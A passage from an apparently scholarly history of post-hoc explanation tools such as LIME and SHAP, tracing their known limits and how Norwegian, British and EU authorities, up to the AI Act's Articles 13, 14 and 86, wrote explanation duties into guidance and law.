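Work published after the proposal could not have influenced its drafters, but it helps show whether the early warnings were right. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues showed that SHAP and other methods disagreed about the same decision. They also tested counterfactuals, which had escaped most of the earlier criticism. Using the German credit data, they generated counterfactuals for a typical person from one model and found that fewer than half worked on a different model that had made the same decision. An applicant who does what the bank suggested may therefore be refused again if the bank has since replaced its model.

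Two theoretical papers from 2023 examined Shapley values that had been computed exactly. In both papers, a fact is relevant if it appears in some minimal rule that guarantees the prediction, meaning a rule that would lose the guarantee if any condition were removed. For example, suppose a lender refuses anybody with a past default or a low income. For an applicant with a default and a good income, the default alone guarantees refusal, so her income is irrelevant in this sense. If half of the reference group have defaulted and half, independently, have low incomes, the average chance of refusal is 75%. SHAP then gives her default +37.5 points but still gives her income −12.5 points.

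That share is fairly harmless, and a defender could say it correctly shows that a good income is generally an advantage. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports worse cases, in which a relevant fact gets a share of zero while an irrelevant one gets more. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant fact can outrank a relevant one in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs. Faster computers or better approximations would not help, because the exact values are themselves misleading. The proofs show that such models exist but not how common they are among the models lenders use.

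Researchers have partly repaired these methods. Bordt and colleagues cite principled ways to choose the size of LIME's neighbourhood and to measure how uncertain its explanations are. Tests like the scrambling experiment can rule out methods that ignore the model. But a growing number of reasonable methods and settings still give different answers. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to add knowledge of cause and effect to the Shapley value, so that a cause gets the credit instead of its consequences. This would solve the problem of duplicate columns if the analyst knew which fact caused which. But the explanation would then depend on the analyst's beliefs about causes, which a bank and a refused applicant may disagree about.

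Almost six years after Slack and colleagues demonstrated the deception, researchers were still proposing defences against it, including *SHLIME* (2025). In 2024, after the European Parliament had endorsed the AI Act, Chung and colleagues reported that even the best methods often gave wrong, misleading or incomplete explanations, and that none was clearly better than the rest.

In May 2026, Lee, Liu and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that if "we trusted interpretability", explanations could become a better way to evaluate models than accuracy scores alone. They wrote that this would require researchers to make claims that others can test, reproduce and use to predict what a model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for evidence-based standards nine years earlier.

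### What defenders of the tools reply

Defenders can point out that much of this criticism concerns a use for which the tools are badly suited. Bordt and colleagues, among the sharpest critics, accept that post-hoc explanations are useful in cooperative settings, such as scientific research and finding faults in a model. Explanations helped researchers find real faults, including models' reliance on newsgroup headers and on the copyright notice in horse photographs.

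A developer who reads that income was the main reason for a refusal can check this by changing the income and running the model again. If the explanation was misleading, she has lost only a little time. The refused applicant has only the letter and cannot run the model. An explanation that is right most of the time may therefore be good enough for the developer but not for the applicant. The census experiment somewhat weakens the case that it is good enough for developers, because the data scientists missed many of the planted faults even while using a tool.

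A defender might add that an imperfect reason is better than none. A SHAP explanation at least ranks the facts, unlike the letter in the Working Party's example, and the ranking will often be the same whichever sensible reference group the lender uses. When the ranking differs between groups, the lender can choose the version that is hardest to contest. A regulator could remove that choice by prescribing a reference group, but Bordt and colleagues note that there are no clear criteria for choosing one in credit lending.

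## What British and Norwegian authorities wrote, 2018 to 2020

Norway's data protection authority and a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, reported on AI in early 2018, when published warnings about explanation software were still mostly general. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its guidance in May 2020, after most of the important warnings had appeared. All three bodies wanted companies to explain AI decisions to the people affected, but they differed on what should happen if a company could not.

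### How LIME got into a Norwegian report

*Artificial intelligence and privacy* (2018), by the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, is dated January, and CR-online, a German computer law site, gives its publication date as 2 February. Datatilsynet's staff called the work a learning process and thanked the organisations that had helped them, including Google, a savings bank, several research institutes, the campaign group Privacy International and the ICO.

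The Norwegian Tax Administration had tested about 500 variables and used 30 of them in a model that selects tax returns for checking. It admitted that it did not necessarily know why the model ranked a particular taxpayer as high risk.

Datatilsynet listed DARPA's programme and LIME among the possible ways round such black boxes. It said LIME produces explanations that "ordinary people can understand", and gave the example of a picture in which LIME shows the parts that influenced the model. Datatilsynet thought this made it easy for anyone to follow the basis for a decision.

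The footnote to this passage cites a tutorial that LIME's inventors had published with the computing publisher O'Reilly. They wrote that "both machine learning experts and lay users greatly benefit" from explanations like LIME's. The lay users were the Mechanical Turk workers who had compared and repaired classifiers, not people who had received a decision about themselves. Datatilsynet had used a finding about judging models to make a claim about understanding decisions.

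The tutorial also omits both limits that the inventors named in their paper. Datatilsynet did not repeat the tutorial's caution that an explanation of one patient's flu diagnosis probably does not describe how the model treats all patients, or its recommendation of LIME to "machine learning practitioners".

It warned that the methods on its list "have not been evaluated in practice" and might be technically unsuitable for the time being. The same warning covered every method, including synthetic training data and a form of encryption that lets software process data while they stay encrypted. It was too harsh on LIME, which its inventors had tested on people, and too vague to tell readers how LIME might fail.

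Datatilsynet's legal expectations did not depend on LIME. It wrote that a person must be able to understand the result of an automated decision, but that a company need not open the black box to achieve this. The explanation should show why the decision came out as it did "or what needs to change in order for a different decision to be reached". A footnote to that sentence cites the counterfactual paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, then less than four months old. Datatilsynet made its idea one of two acceptable forms of explanation, whereas the Article 29 Working Party had only put the paper on a reading list.

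Datatilsynet accepted that the GDPR's articles do not mention a right to explanation and that a recital cannot create one. But when it quoted Recital 71, which describes a right to an explanation of the decision reached after "such assessment", it added a word in brackets to make this "such an [automated] assessment". The drafting history leaves open the possibility that the recital means the human assessment, and the added word rules that out. Datatilsynet found no right to an explanation when an employee makes the decision with a model's help, but it still expected companies to give similar explanations in those cases.

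Datatilsynet also thought documents would be enough for most of its own inspections. If it suspected that a company's account was false, it could ask for a demonstration of the system, and for a complex model it might hire outside experts. It did not suggest using LIME for this. A company that could not account for its use of personal data risked a fine or a ban on the processing. An administrative law unrelated to AI already required Norwegian public bodies to state the main considerations behind their decisions. So the explanation software did influence what Datatilsynet wrote, but a Norwegian bank would have had much the same duties without that influence.

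### What companies told the Lords

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence went much further in *AI in the UK* (2018) and asked for a ban on some unexplained systems. Its members visited DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and heard from companies, academics and campaigners. Their chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, told the House that they had worked for nine months (Hansard, *Monday 19th November 2018*, 2018).

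Some witnesses thought explanation was the wrong goal. Timothy Lanfear of the chip maker Nvidia argued that people already use systems too complex to grasp as a whole, and can test them piece by piece. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems that pass standardised tests, regardless of how they work. Others said it was unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, who can also be hard to understand.

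The committee sorted the remaining proposals into two groups. Proposals for technical transparency would let experts see how a system was built, for instance by reading its source code. Under proposals for explainability, the system would explain the information and logic behind its decisions. The committee thought explainability would usually be more useful to citizens, partly because source code does not show why a system made a particular decision.

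Google, IBM and Microsoft had all told the committee that they were committed to developing interpretable machine learning. Microsoft mentioned its work on best practices, and Google its "Glassbox" framework. Google's researchers used that name for work on models whose behaviour they restricted in advance, for example so that a higher income could never make a loan applicant look riskier. This differed from tools like LIME, which explain black-box models, but the committee mentioned Glassbox in the same paragraph as systems that translate a model's decisions for human operators.

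IBM's explanation dashboards and Google's What-If Tool both came out in September 2018, five months after the committee reported. The companies were therefore describing plans to the committee, which used the word "commitment".

Google was less accommodating about opening its systems to inspection. According to The Register's *Transparent algorithms?* (2017), its submission to a parallel House of Commons inquiry argued that letting outsiders examine how an algorithm makes decisions, even under controlled conditions, "magnifies the risk of gaming and hacking" and might expose personal data. A company with this view has an obvious interest in steering Parliament from transparency towards explanation. But the Lords had independent reasons for preferring explanation, so their preference doesn't show that Google persuaded them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, for example, told them that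 users need information they can understand and criticise, and that telling everybody everything could be unhelpful.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned Google and Microsoft in person. The witness list in its *Oral evidence* (2017) includes Martin Wattenberg of Google, who later helped create the What-If Tool. In its May 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, the committee discussed the right to explanation together with audits, certification and ethics boards.

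### The law as the Lords understood it

IBM was also among the witnesses who told the Lords that Article 22 of the GDPR contains a "right to an explanation". The committee repeated this as fact, although the article does not mention an explanation.

Sandra Wachter, who had argued that the right to an explanation did not exist, also gave evidence. The committee said that the Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament, went further than the GDPR towards enshrining the right, and quoted her praise for the bill in support. But an explanation was not among the improvements she listed, which were that people would learn the outcome, could ask for reconsideration, and could ask for a decision not made by an algorithm.

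Michael Veale pointed out a larger gap. He wrote that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, because organisations often use the software to support a human decision, for instance in detecting child abuse. He preferred the French law of 2016, which covers decisions that public bodies take "on the basis of" algorithmic processing.

Witnesses generally thought the GDPR had added impetus to work on explainable AI. The committee's sources for this were the employers' federation CBI, the free-speech group Article 19, the online grocer Ocado and the ICO (2017), which had submitted its evidence in September. The committee did not cite the three technology companies whose explanation work it had just described. The passage is decent evidence that people expected the law to increase demand for explanation tools, but weak evidence of why the toolmakers had started building them.

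### A full explanation or a delay

The committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It acknowledged that thorough explanations were "not yet possible" for systems such as deep neural networks, and that this might mean delaying their use for particular purposes until there was another solution. In safety-critical fields, the committee wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were less powerful or accurate. Seven months later, Rudin took a similar position on high-stakes decisions, but she expected more transparent models to lose little accuracy.

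LIME and SHAP could already produce an explanation for any neural network. The committee named neither in its discussion of intelligible AI, so either it did not know about them or it did not consider their output thorough. It also did not mention that an explanation could satisfy its reader and still be wrong. A bank could have met the demand, as worded, with software that gave neat reasons that did not match how its model made decisions.

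This is the closest match so far between an official document and van Lente's cycle. Companies told the committee that they were working on explanation systems, and the committee wanted to turn that research aim into a requirement that developers include such systems in AI products before anyone uses the products. But van Lente's model would lead us to expect officials to treat the promise as practically kept, whereas the committee proposed keeping the riskier systems off the market until companies fulfilled it.

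The committee could only recommend a ban, and others weakened its demand somewhat when they repeated it. In October 2020, Parliament's science office published *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for members, which notes that it may be impossible to explain some outputs completely. It summarises the Lords' recommendation as a rule against using a system with substantial impact unless it can produce "an explanation of its decisions". This summary omits the words "full and satisfactory", so LIME would meet the requirement as summarised.

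### The Royal Society's warning

In November 2019 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a policy briefing called *Explainable AI*. Unlike the two reports from 2018, it warns that a post-hoc explanation can be plausible without accurately reflecting how the system works, and that a convincing one could lead people to trust an untrustworthy system.

Lipton and Rudin had made these points to computer scientists, and the briefing put them in language a civil servant could follow. The Royal Society added that explanation alone cannot settle who is accountable for a decision and may not always be the priority. It did not recommend a ban or a particular tool. The Society has since archived the briefing's web page, with a note that it may not represent the Society's current position.

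### Where the ICO's project came from

The ICO's guidance began as industrial policy. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti published a review for the government on how to expand the British AI industry. To encourage the use of AI, they recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government adopted the idea in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, the same month as the Lords report. Hackston (2021) used the same reasoning in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*, writing for the ICO that AI's economic benefits are only possible if people trust organisations to use their information fairly.

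This origin fits none of the four accounts very well. Although the GDPR was about to apply, Hall and Pesenti wanted explanations mainly so that the public would accept AI, and they were not responding to a demonstration of LIME.

The ICO and the Turing called their work Project ExplAIn. They met companies and other organisations, and helped commission two citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the public who heard evidence over five days. The jurors compared three imaginary systems in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, recruiting staff and dealing with offenders. The more accurate a system was, the less explanation it could give. Jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical situations, but valued explanation at least as much in recruitment and in dealing with offenders.

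The exercise assumed the trade-off between accuracy and readability that Gunning had drawn in his "notional" chart for DARPA. Jurors were not offered a system that was both readable and as accurate as the best, though Rudin says one is usually available. Their votes therefore show what people would give up if they had to choose, but not whether the choice is necessary.

The ICO concluded that no single explanation suits every case. Writing on its behalf, Hubbard (2019) asked in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* whether a person should get the same information about a criminal justice decision as about a healthcare decision. When the ICO opened a consultation on the draft guidance that December, it also reported that most jurors thought that where a human would normally explain a decision, an explanation of an AI decision should be similar to a human one, which for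 a refusal would not usually be a bar chart of feature shares.

### Six kinds of explanation

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute published on 20 May 2020, distinguishes six types of explanation. The table applies them to the applicant whom a lender refused because of a low income and a past default.

| Type | What the lender would tell her | Could LIME or SHAP supply it? |
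|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system assessed her as it did, in plain language | Yes, if somebody puts the output into words |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | No |
| Data | What data the lender used about her, and what data trained the model | Only part of it |
| Fairness | What the lender did to avoid bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants | No, because this requires comparing many decisions |
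| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | No |
| Impact | What effects on her and on society the lender considered and monitors | No |

An organisation chooses which types of explanation to put first based on five factors: its field, the impact on the person, the data, how urgent the decision is, and who will read the explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* also distinguishes information about how an organisation designed and runs a system from information about a single decision. The lender can supply the first kind from its own records.

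Explanation software therefore has a clear but small role. This resembles the theory of Gyevnar and colleagues, in which lawyers treat transparency as a means to ends such as accountability. It is also much more than the lender in the Article 29 Working Party's example had to tell the applicant.

The guidance covers decisions AI makes alone and also those it assists, which were the gap Veale had described to the Lords. A bank employee who uses a model's recommendation to approve or refuse loans would need to explain the model's part in each decision.

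### What the ICO wrote about the tools

The ICO and the Turing told organisations to consider readable models first. An organisation could still use a black box if it had thought through the risks beforehand and had "supplementary" tools, their term for post-hoc methods, that could give people meaningful information about the reasons for a result.

They then cautioned the organisation about those tools. A checklist in the ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* requires the organisation to confirm that the tools suit its purpose, accept that they do not provide "a full picture" of the black box, and explain this limitation to the staff who use the system and the people it affects.

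The ICO's *Annexe 3* is a table of supplementary methods and their limitations. Its first entry is the surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Surrogates often fail to capture all the interactions between features, and one that is simple enough to understand may be too simple to represent the original.

The ICO and the Turing warned that nobody has settled how to define the neighbourhood of a case in LIME, and that small changes to the neighbourhood can produce very different explanations. We saw this effect on a small scale with the lender's model. The ICO and the Turing also wrote that LIME's simple model can become unreliable after tiny changes to the system it approximates.

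For SHAP, they named the heavy computation that exact values require, the accuracy lost through shortcuts, and the assumption that features are independent. The last was one of two problems Kumar and colleagues had described in February 2020. In the entry on counterfactuals, they noted that a result may have so many counterfactuals that any selection looks arbitrary. Bordt and colleagues later confirmed this with the German credit data.

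The annexe shows that officials in at least one country knew the main limits of the tools before they decided what to ask for. They had help from their co-author, a research institute. Datatilsynet had also consulted researchers, but for LIME it relied on a tutorial by the tool's inventors.

The checklist still leaves organisations to decide whether a tool is suitable, and a lender that wants to avoid challenges is a poor judge of that. It also asks for tools that offer people "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable accounts" of the model's logic. An applicant can tell whether an account is plausible and understandable, but only somebody with access to the model can tell whether it is accurate. An honest warning that the explanation is incomplete does not help her find out what is missing.

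### Whether the demands changed with the caveats

The caveats became more specific. In 2018 Datatilsynet gave a single warning covering a list of technologies, and the Lords thought thorough explanations of neural networks were not yet available. The ICO and the Turing later described how particular methods go wrong, including some problems that better software would not fix.

The demands changed less consistently. Suppose the lender's model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Datatilsynet would have let the lender use it if the applicant could understand why she was refused or what would have to change. The Lords would have made the lender delay using it. The ICO would have allowed it if the lender used a supplementary tool, warned about the tool's limits, and gave the applicant the other kinds of information relevant to her case. Between April 2018 and May 2020, British officials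 became more willing to accept these tools even as they learned more about their weaknesses.

The Lords were recommending new policy and could be as strict as they liked, whereas the ICO was interpreting a law that does not ban black boxes and had promised the government guidance that would help companies adopt AI. The contrast between them therefore does not show that knowledge made officials lenient. The ICO's other requirements, such as bias tests and accuracy figures, are a sensible response to unreliable tools because they do not depend on LIME or SHAP being right. Of these documents, the ICO's text is the best evidence that officials knowingly asked for something other than a tool's output. The exception is the rationale explanation of a black box, because the ICO and the Turing had just listed reasons to distrust the only software available for producing one.

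### The guidance in 2026

The ICO and the Turing stated in 2020 that the guidance was not a statutory code, so an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Simmons & Simmons' *ICO publishes final guidance on explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) still describes it as the first detailed account of the approach the regulator expects. The Turing's David Leslie sent the guidance to NIST, the American standards agency, with his comments on a draft about explainable AI.

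The ICO still publishes the guidance it wrote with The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), in a revised version from October 2022. A government web page, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2025), directed readers to the guidance in January 2025.

The law behind it has since changed. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Companies may now make fully automated decisions in more circumstances, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. According to a notice above the ICO's page on the six explanation types, all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

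## From the EU expert group to the AI Act

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published their demands and their doubts about explanation tools in the same guidance. The European Commission got its principles from a committee of outside experts and its technical doubts from its own scientists, who had both reported before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

### The expert group's guidelines

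The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its 52 members included academics, campaigners and employees of Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, Airbus and other companies. The European consumer organisation BEUC and DigitalEurope, a trade body to which Microsoft belongs, also had seats. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that industry had too much influence. His example was the softening of "red lines" (uses of AI that he wanted Europe to rule out), not the passages on explanation.

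The guidelines of April 2019 rest on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The last came from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which had proposed it in 2018 as an addition to the usual principles of medical ethics. Floridi also sat on the expert group, and had co-written the 2016 paper arguing that the GDPR contained no right to explanation.

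Under this principle, organisations should be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and the system's decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible". The group accepted that explaining why a model produced a particular output is not always possible. For black boxes it suggested other measures, such as records that let someone trace a result, audits, and clear communication about what the system can do. The group was therefore asking for something other than an explanation tool's output, a year before the ICO did so in more detail.

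In a short passage on "explanation methods", the expert group treated explainable AI as a field of research and called the explanation of neural networks "still an open challenge". Francesca Rossi, an IBM employee, was a member, but the group did not repeat the promise IBM had made for its dashboards seven months earlier. It illustrated the challenge with a classifier that could mistake a school bus for an ostrich after small changes to the data. In that example the classifier's answer changes, but Ghorbani and colleagues had shown in 2017 that an explanation can change even when the answer stays the same, which is the greater worry for anyone who relies on explanations.

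The guidelines came with a trial checklist for developers. Its questions included whether they had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible, and whether they had designed for interpretability from the start. More than 350 organisations took part in the trial. The final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* of July 2020, had only two main questions on explainability: whether the developer had explained the system's decisions to its users, and whether it kept surveying them to check whether they understood.

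A company could answer yes to both questions with a LIME chart that gave the wrong reasons, because people can understand an explanation that is wrong. The list no longer included the question about simpler models, which had come closest to Rudin's position. The group may just have wanted a shorter list, but the change suited anyone who preferred to keep a black-box model and explain its decisions afterwards.

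### What the Commission's own scientists wrote

Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, were much more direct about the tools than the expert group had been. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2020, they wrote that most interpretability methods are statistical and so "subject to uncertainty or errors". The methods' outputs "do not then constitute a true statement" and need careful analysis of their own.

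They distinguished three levels of transparency: knowing how a model computes its output, how its makers specified and trained it, and why it behaves as it does. They judged that AI systems at the time generally did not reach the third level. They also questioned the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability, noting that a simpler model with well-chosen features can offer both.

Their worked example of a counterfactual is less careful. A university's system refuses a student a scholarship and gives three scenarios in which the result would have been different. In one, the student needed more than 11 in mathematics and a class average below 11 in physics. The student already has 12 in mathematics and cannot change the classmates' marks. The researchers did not mention this problem, although Wachter and her co-authors had warned in 2017 that a counterfactual may be useless to the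 person who receives it.

In a European Commission technical report, Hamon and colleagues recommended "explainability-by-design" for systems that could harm people's fundamental rights, along with impact assessments modelled on the GDPR's and standard ways to test robustness. They stated that the report did not represent the Commission's policy. CECE, the association of construction equipment makers, still told its members that the report hinted at future rules, in an article titled *European Commission's technical report hints on the future regulatory framework of AI*.

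The White Paper followed on 19 February 2020, five weeks after Hamon and colleagues published. It proposed that makers of high-risk AI state what a system is for, what it can and cannot do, and how accurate it should be. It did not call for explanations of individual decisions. Explainability appeared in the chapter on research, where the Commission suggested that combining neural networks with hand-written rules might improve it. This placement suggests that the Commission did not think LIME or IBM's dashboards had already solved the problem.

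A more likely trace of the scientists' report appears in the 2021 proposal's article on robustness. Article 15 lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws" as weaknesses of AI that makers must guard against. Hamon and colleagues had used the same three headings in the same order. The first two are standard terms, but the third is unusual enough to suggest that the drafters consulted the report or its authors. The articles on transparency show no similar overlap with the report, and they omit the caution about untrue explanations. When the Commission justified its requirements to Parliament and Council, it cited the expert group's guidelines and the 350 organisations that had tested the checklist.

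### What the sellers of explanation tools wanted

The Commission received 1,215 replies to its consultation on the White Paper, 352 of them from companies and business associations, and about 300 comments on the 2021 proposal. Policy papers that IBM, Google and Microsoft published between 2018 and 2020 show that the companies had mixed interests in a strict duty to explain, even though firms that sold explanation software had an obvious reason to ask for one.

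IBM came closest to asking for such a duty. In *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2020, just before the consultation opened, it argued that any system making significant decisions about people should be able to explain "how and why it arrived at a particular conclusion". But IBM then described mostly paperwork: records of the training data, confidence measures and error analysis. A company could produce all of these without IBM's dashboards.

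Google was more reserved. In *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* (January 2019), it said explanations were good for trust and accountability, but listed technical limits for complex systems, cost, security and commercial secrecy as obstacles. It asked governments for examples of good explanations and for minimum standards that varied by sector. Ten months later, Google began selling its own explanation product. Microsoft had argued in *The Future Computed* (2018) that deep neural networks usually provide nothing that would help people understand the patterns they find, so designers should describe the main elements of a system as clearly as they can.

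The explanation that vendors lobbied for a rule to sell their product therefore fits IBM a little and the other two companies hardly at all. All three earned far more from building and using complex models than from explaining them, and a strict duty to explain them would have put those models at risk. Companies also sound most reasonable in public policy papers, so each would probably have fought a strict rule harder than its papers suggest.

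### Articles 13 and 14, draft by draft

The Commission's proposal placed its main transparency duties on the provider, the company that makes a high-risk system. These duties were meant to help the staff of the organisation that uses the system, rather than people such as a refused loan applicant. The 2021 text called this organisation the "user", and the final Act calls it the "deployer". Article 13 covers what the provider must make clear to the deployer, and Article 14 covers what the people who oversee the system must be able to do.

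The Council agreed its version in December 2022. These are the phrases that bear on explanation.

| Provision | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13(1): the system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it | "to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately" | "to understand and use the system appropriately" | "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" |
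| 14(4)(a): overseers must be able to | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| 14(4)(c): overseers must interpret the output correctly, taking into account | "in particular" the system's characteristics and "the interpretation tools and methods available" | "for example the interpretation tools and methods available" | "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available" |

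The Act comes closest to naming explanation software in Article 14(4)(c), which refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available". In 2021 the drafters told overseers to consider these tools "in particular", which assumes that tools exist and that considering them is part of proper oversight. The Council changed this to "for example", making the tools one aid among several, and the negotiators kept the change. Neither version requires a provider to supply a tool. The Act doesn't specify whether "available" means supplied with the system or obtainable elsewhere, as SHAP is by download.

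The change from "fully" to "properly" made the standard more realistic. Nobody fully understands the limitations of a large neural network, so the original wording might have ruled such systems out if a court had taken it literally.

Article 14 also requires overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not extend this warning to explanations, although Kaur and colleagues had found a year before the proposal that data scientists trusted explanation charts too readily. A loan officer who doubts a score could trust it more after reading a persuasive SHAP chart.

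Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 was much stronger. It would have required providers to use "all technical means available", according to the generally acknowledged state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable. The deployer was meant to know enough about how the system worked to explain its decisions to the people affected.

Parliament's clause would have come close to making explanation software compulsory, because a provider of neural networks could hardly have argued that LIME and SHAP were not technical means available in 2023. The clause did not require the software's output to be true. Negotiators dropped it. The final Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such ability can say that this requirement does not apply.

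### How a right to explanation entered the Act

The Commission's proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI decisions, and the Council's version did not add a right to explanation. Parliament added one in its June 2023 position, as Article 68c. Negotiators cut several parts of it that December and kept the rest as Article 86.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All high-risk systems | Those listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
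| Content of the explanation | The system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Link to the provider's duties | Explanation "pursuant to Article 13(1)" | None |

Annex III is the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Under the narrower scope, a patient whose scan is read by AI in a medical device has no right under Article 86 unless the use is also on that list. The loss of the link to Article 13 matters more to a bank. Parliament's version required the software maker to equip the bank to explain, whereas now the bank must explain even if the maker has given it little information. Parliament's terms "main parameters" and "input data" are close to a description of feature attribution, while the final text's "main elements of the decision taken" could describe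 the contents of a loan officer's letter.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC says it "successfully called for" the right. It cites a 2023 paper on the final negotiations, so the claim is better evidence that BEUC helped defend the right than that BEUC invented it. Still, BEUC is the only party in this history known to have claimed the article as its achievement, and it does not sell explanation software.

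In the Commission's current version on the AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86* applies to a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed system. The decision need not be fully automated, so the article covers the AI-assisted decisions that Veale thought the GDPR missed. The accompanying recital narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a recital and an article differ on explanation, as they did in the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a refused applicant who is entitled to an explanation under the GDPR must use the GDPR.

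BEUC reads Article 86 broadly, arguing that an explanation must let people recognise any violation of their rights, including biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. It relies on the purposive reasoning of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and on the wording the two provisions share, though that is really only the word "meaningful". If BEUC is right, a chart of feature shares could not satisfy Article 86 on its own, because it doesn't show how the bank tested its data or whether an employee looked at the case. BEUC wants official guidelines to settle this and to require a reasoned refusal whenever a company thinks it owes no explanation.

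### Whether the Act requires explanation software

*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case that the proposed Act neither required explanation software nor banned black boxes. It described a debate between people who thought the Act would force companies to replace black boxes with transparent models and people who thought explanation tools could help companies comply. The proposal pursued its aims through documentation and human oversight, which was sensible because the tools were still being researched and had known limits.

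The argument depends on how much Articles 13 and 14 leave the provider to decide. A bank's staff can interpret a credit score "appropriately" without a reason for each individual score if they know what it predicts, how accurate it is, for whom it works badly and when to ignore it. The interpretation tools in Article 14(4)(c) need to be considered only if they exist.

The eleven authors included all three researchers who had written the 2020 report on the tools' limits, and Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the Act at the Commission. The paper is the best evidence that people close to the drafting understood the tools and chose not to require them. But it was written in 2023 about a 2021 text, and its authors may have read into the law a caution they developed later. Their intentions would not bind a court in any case.

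The paper was also presented at a conference held from 12 to 15 June 2023. Parliament voted for a right to explanation on 14 June, so the paper could not address that vote.

The strongest reply starts from that right. Documentation written before a system goes on sale can describe the model, but it cannot explain why one applicant failed. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because a neural network put her chance of refusal at 70% and the bank's limit is 50%. The officer can truthfully explain the system's role, and could argue that the score was the main element of the decision, but the applicant still does not know what to contest. If judges interpret "clear and meaningful" as the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR, the bank must tell her which of her data mattered and how. With a neural network, the bank can find that out only with a post-hoc method, which may be as simple as changing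 her data and running the model again.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) conclude more broadly, in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, that the new laws "implicitly" require explainable AI. That goes too far for Articles 13 and 14, where the wording of Panigutti and her co-authors is more accurate. It is about right for Article 86, except when a bank uses a readable model such as a short scorecard, because the bank can then give the applicant her points without using LIME.

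### Scoring the tools against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues, two computer scientists and a lawyer, also asked which methods suit which article. From 30 surveys of the field, covering more than 100 methods, they concentrated on those the surveys cite most often, and ten appear in their results. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness (whether small changes or deliberate manipulation upset the explanation) and complexity. They took their first estimates from ChatGPT and revised every one after reviewing the literature.

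The lawyer coded which properties each article requires. On this reading, an explanation for an affected person under Article 86 must be faithful, stable and short but does not have to be complete. The information for the bank's staff under Articles 13 and 14 should be reasonably complete and can be long. The technical documentation required by Article 11 must describe the model as a whole, so LIME, which explains single cases, does not qualify.

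The score for method *a* under article *r* averages the headings that the article makes relevant:

$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{p\in R_r}\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

*R* is the set of relevant headings, and *s* runs over the properties under each. The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a desirable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. Ratings are divided by five. The whole term is zero if the method works at the wrong level or the wrong time for the article.

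For Article 86, SHAP scores 5 out of 5 on both relevant faithfulness properties, 4 on both robustness properties and 3 for brevity, so its overall score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.80. The same calculation gives these results for four of the methods. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, produces a short if-then rule that nearly guarantees the outcome.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 total |
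|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

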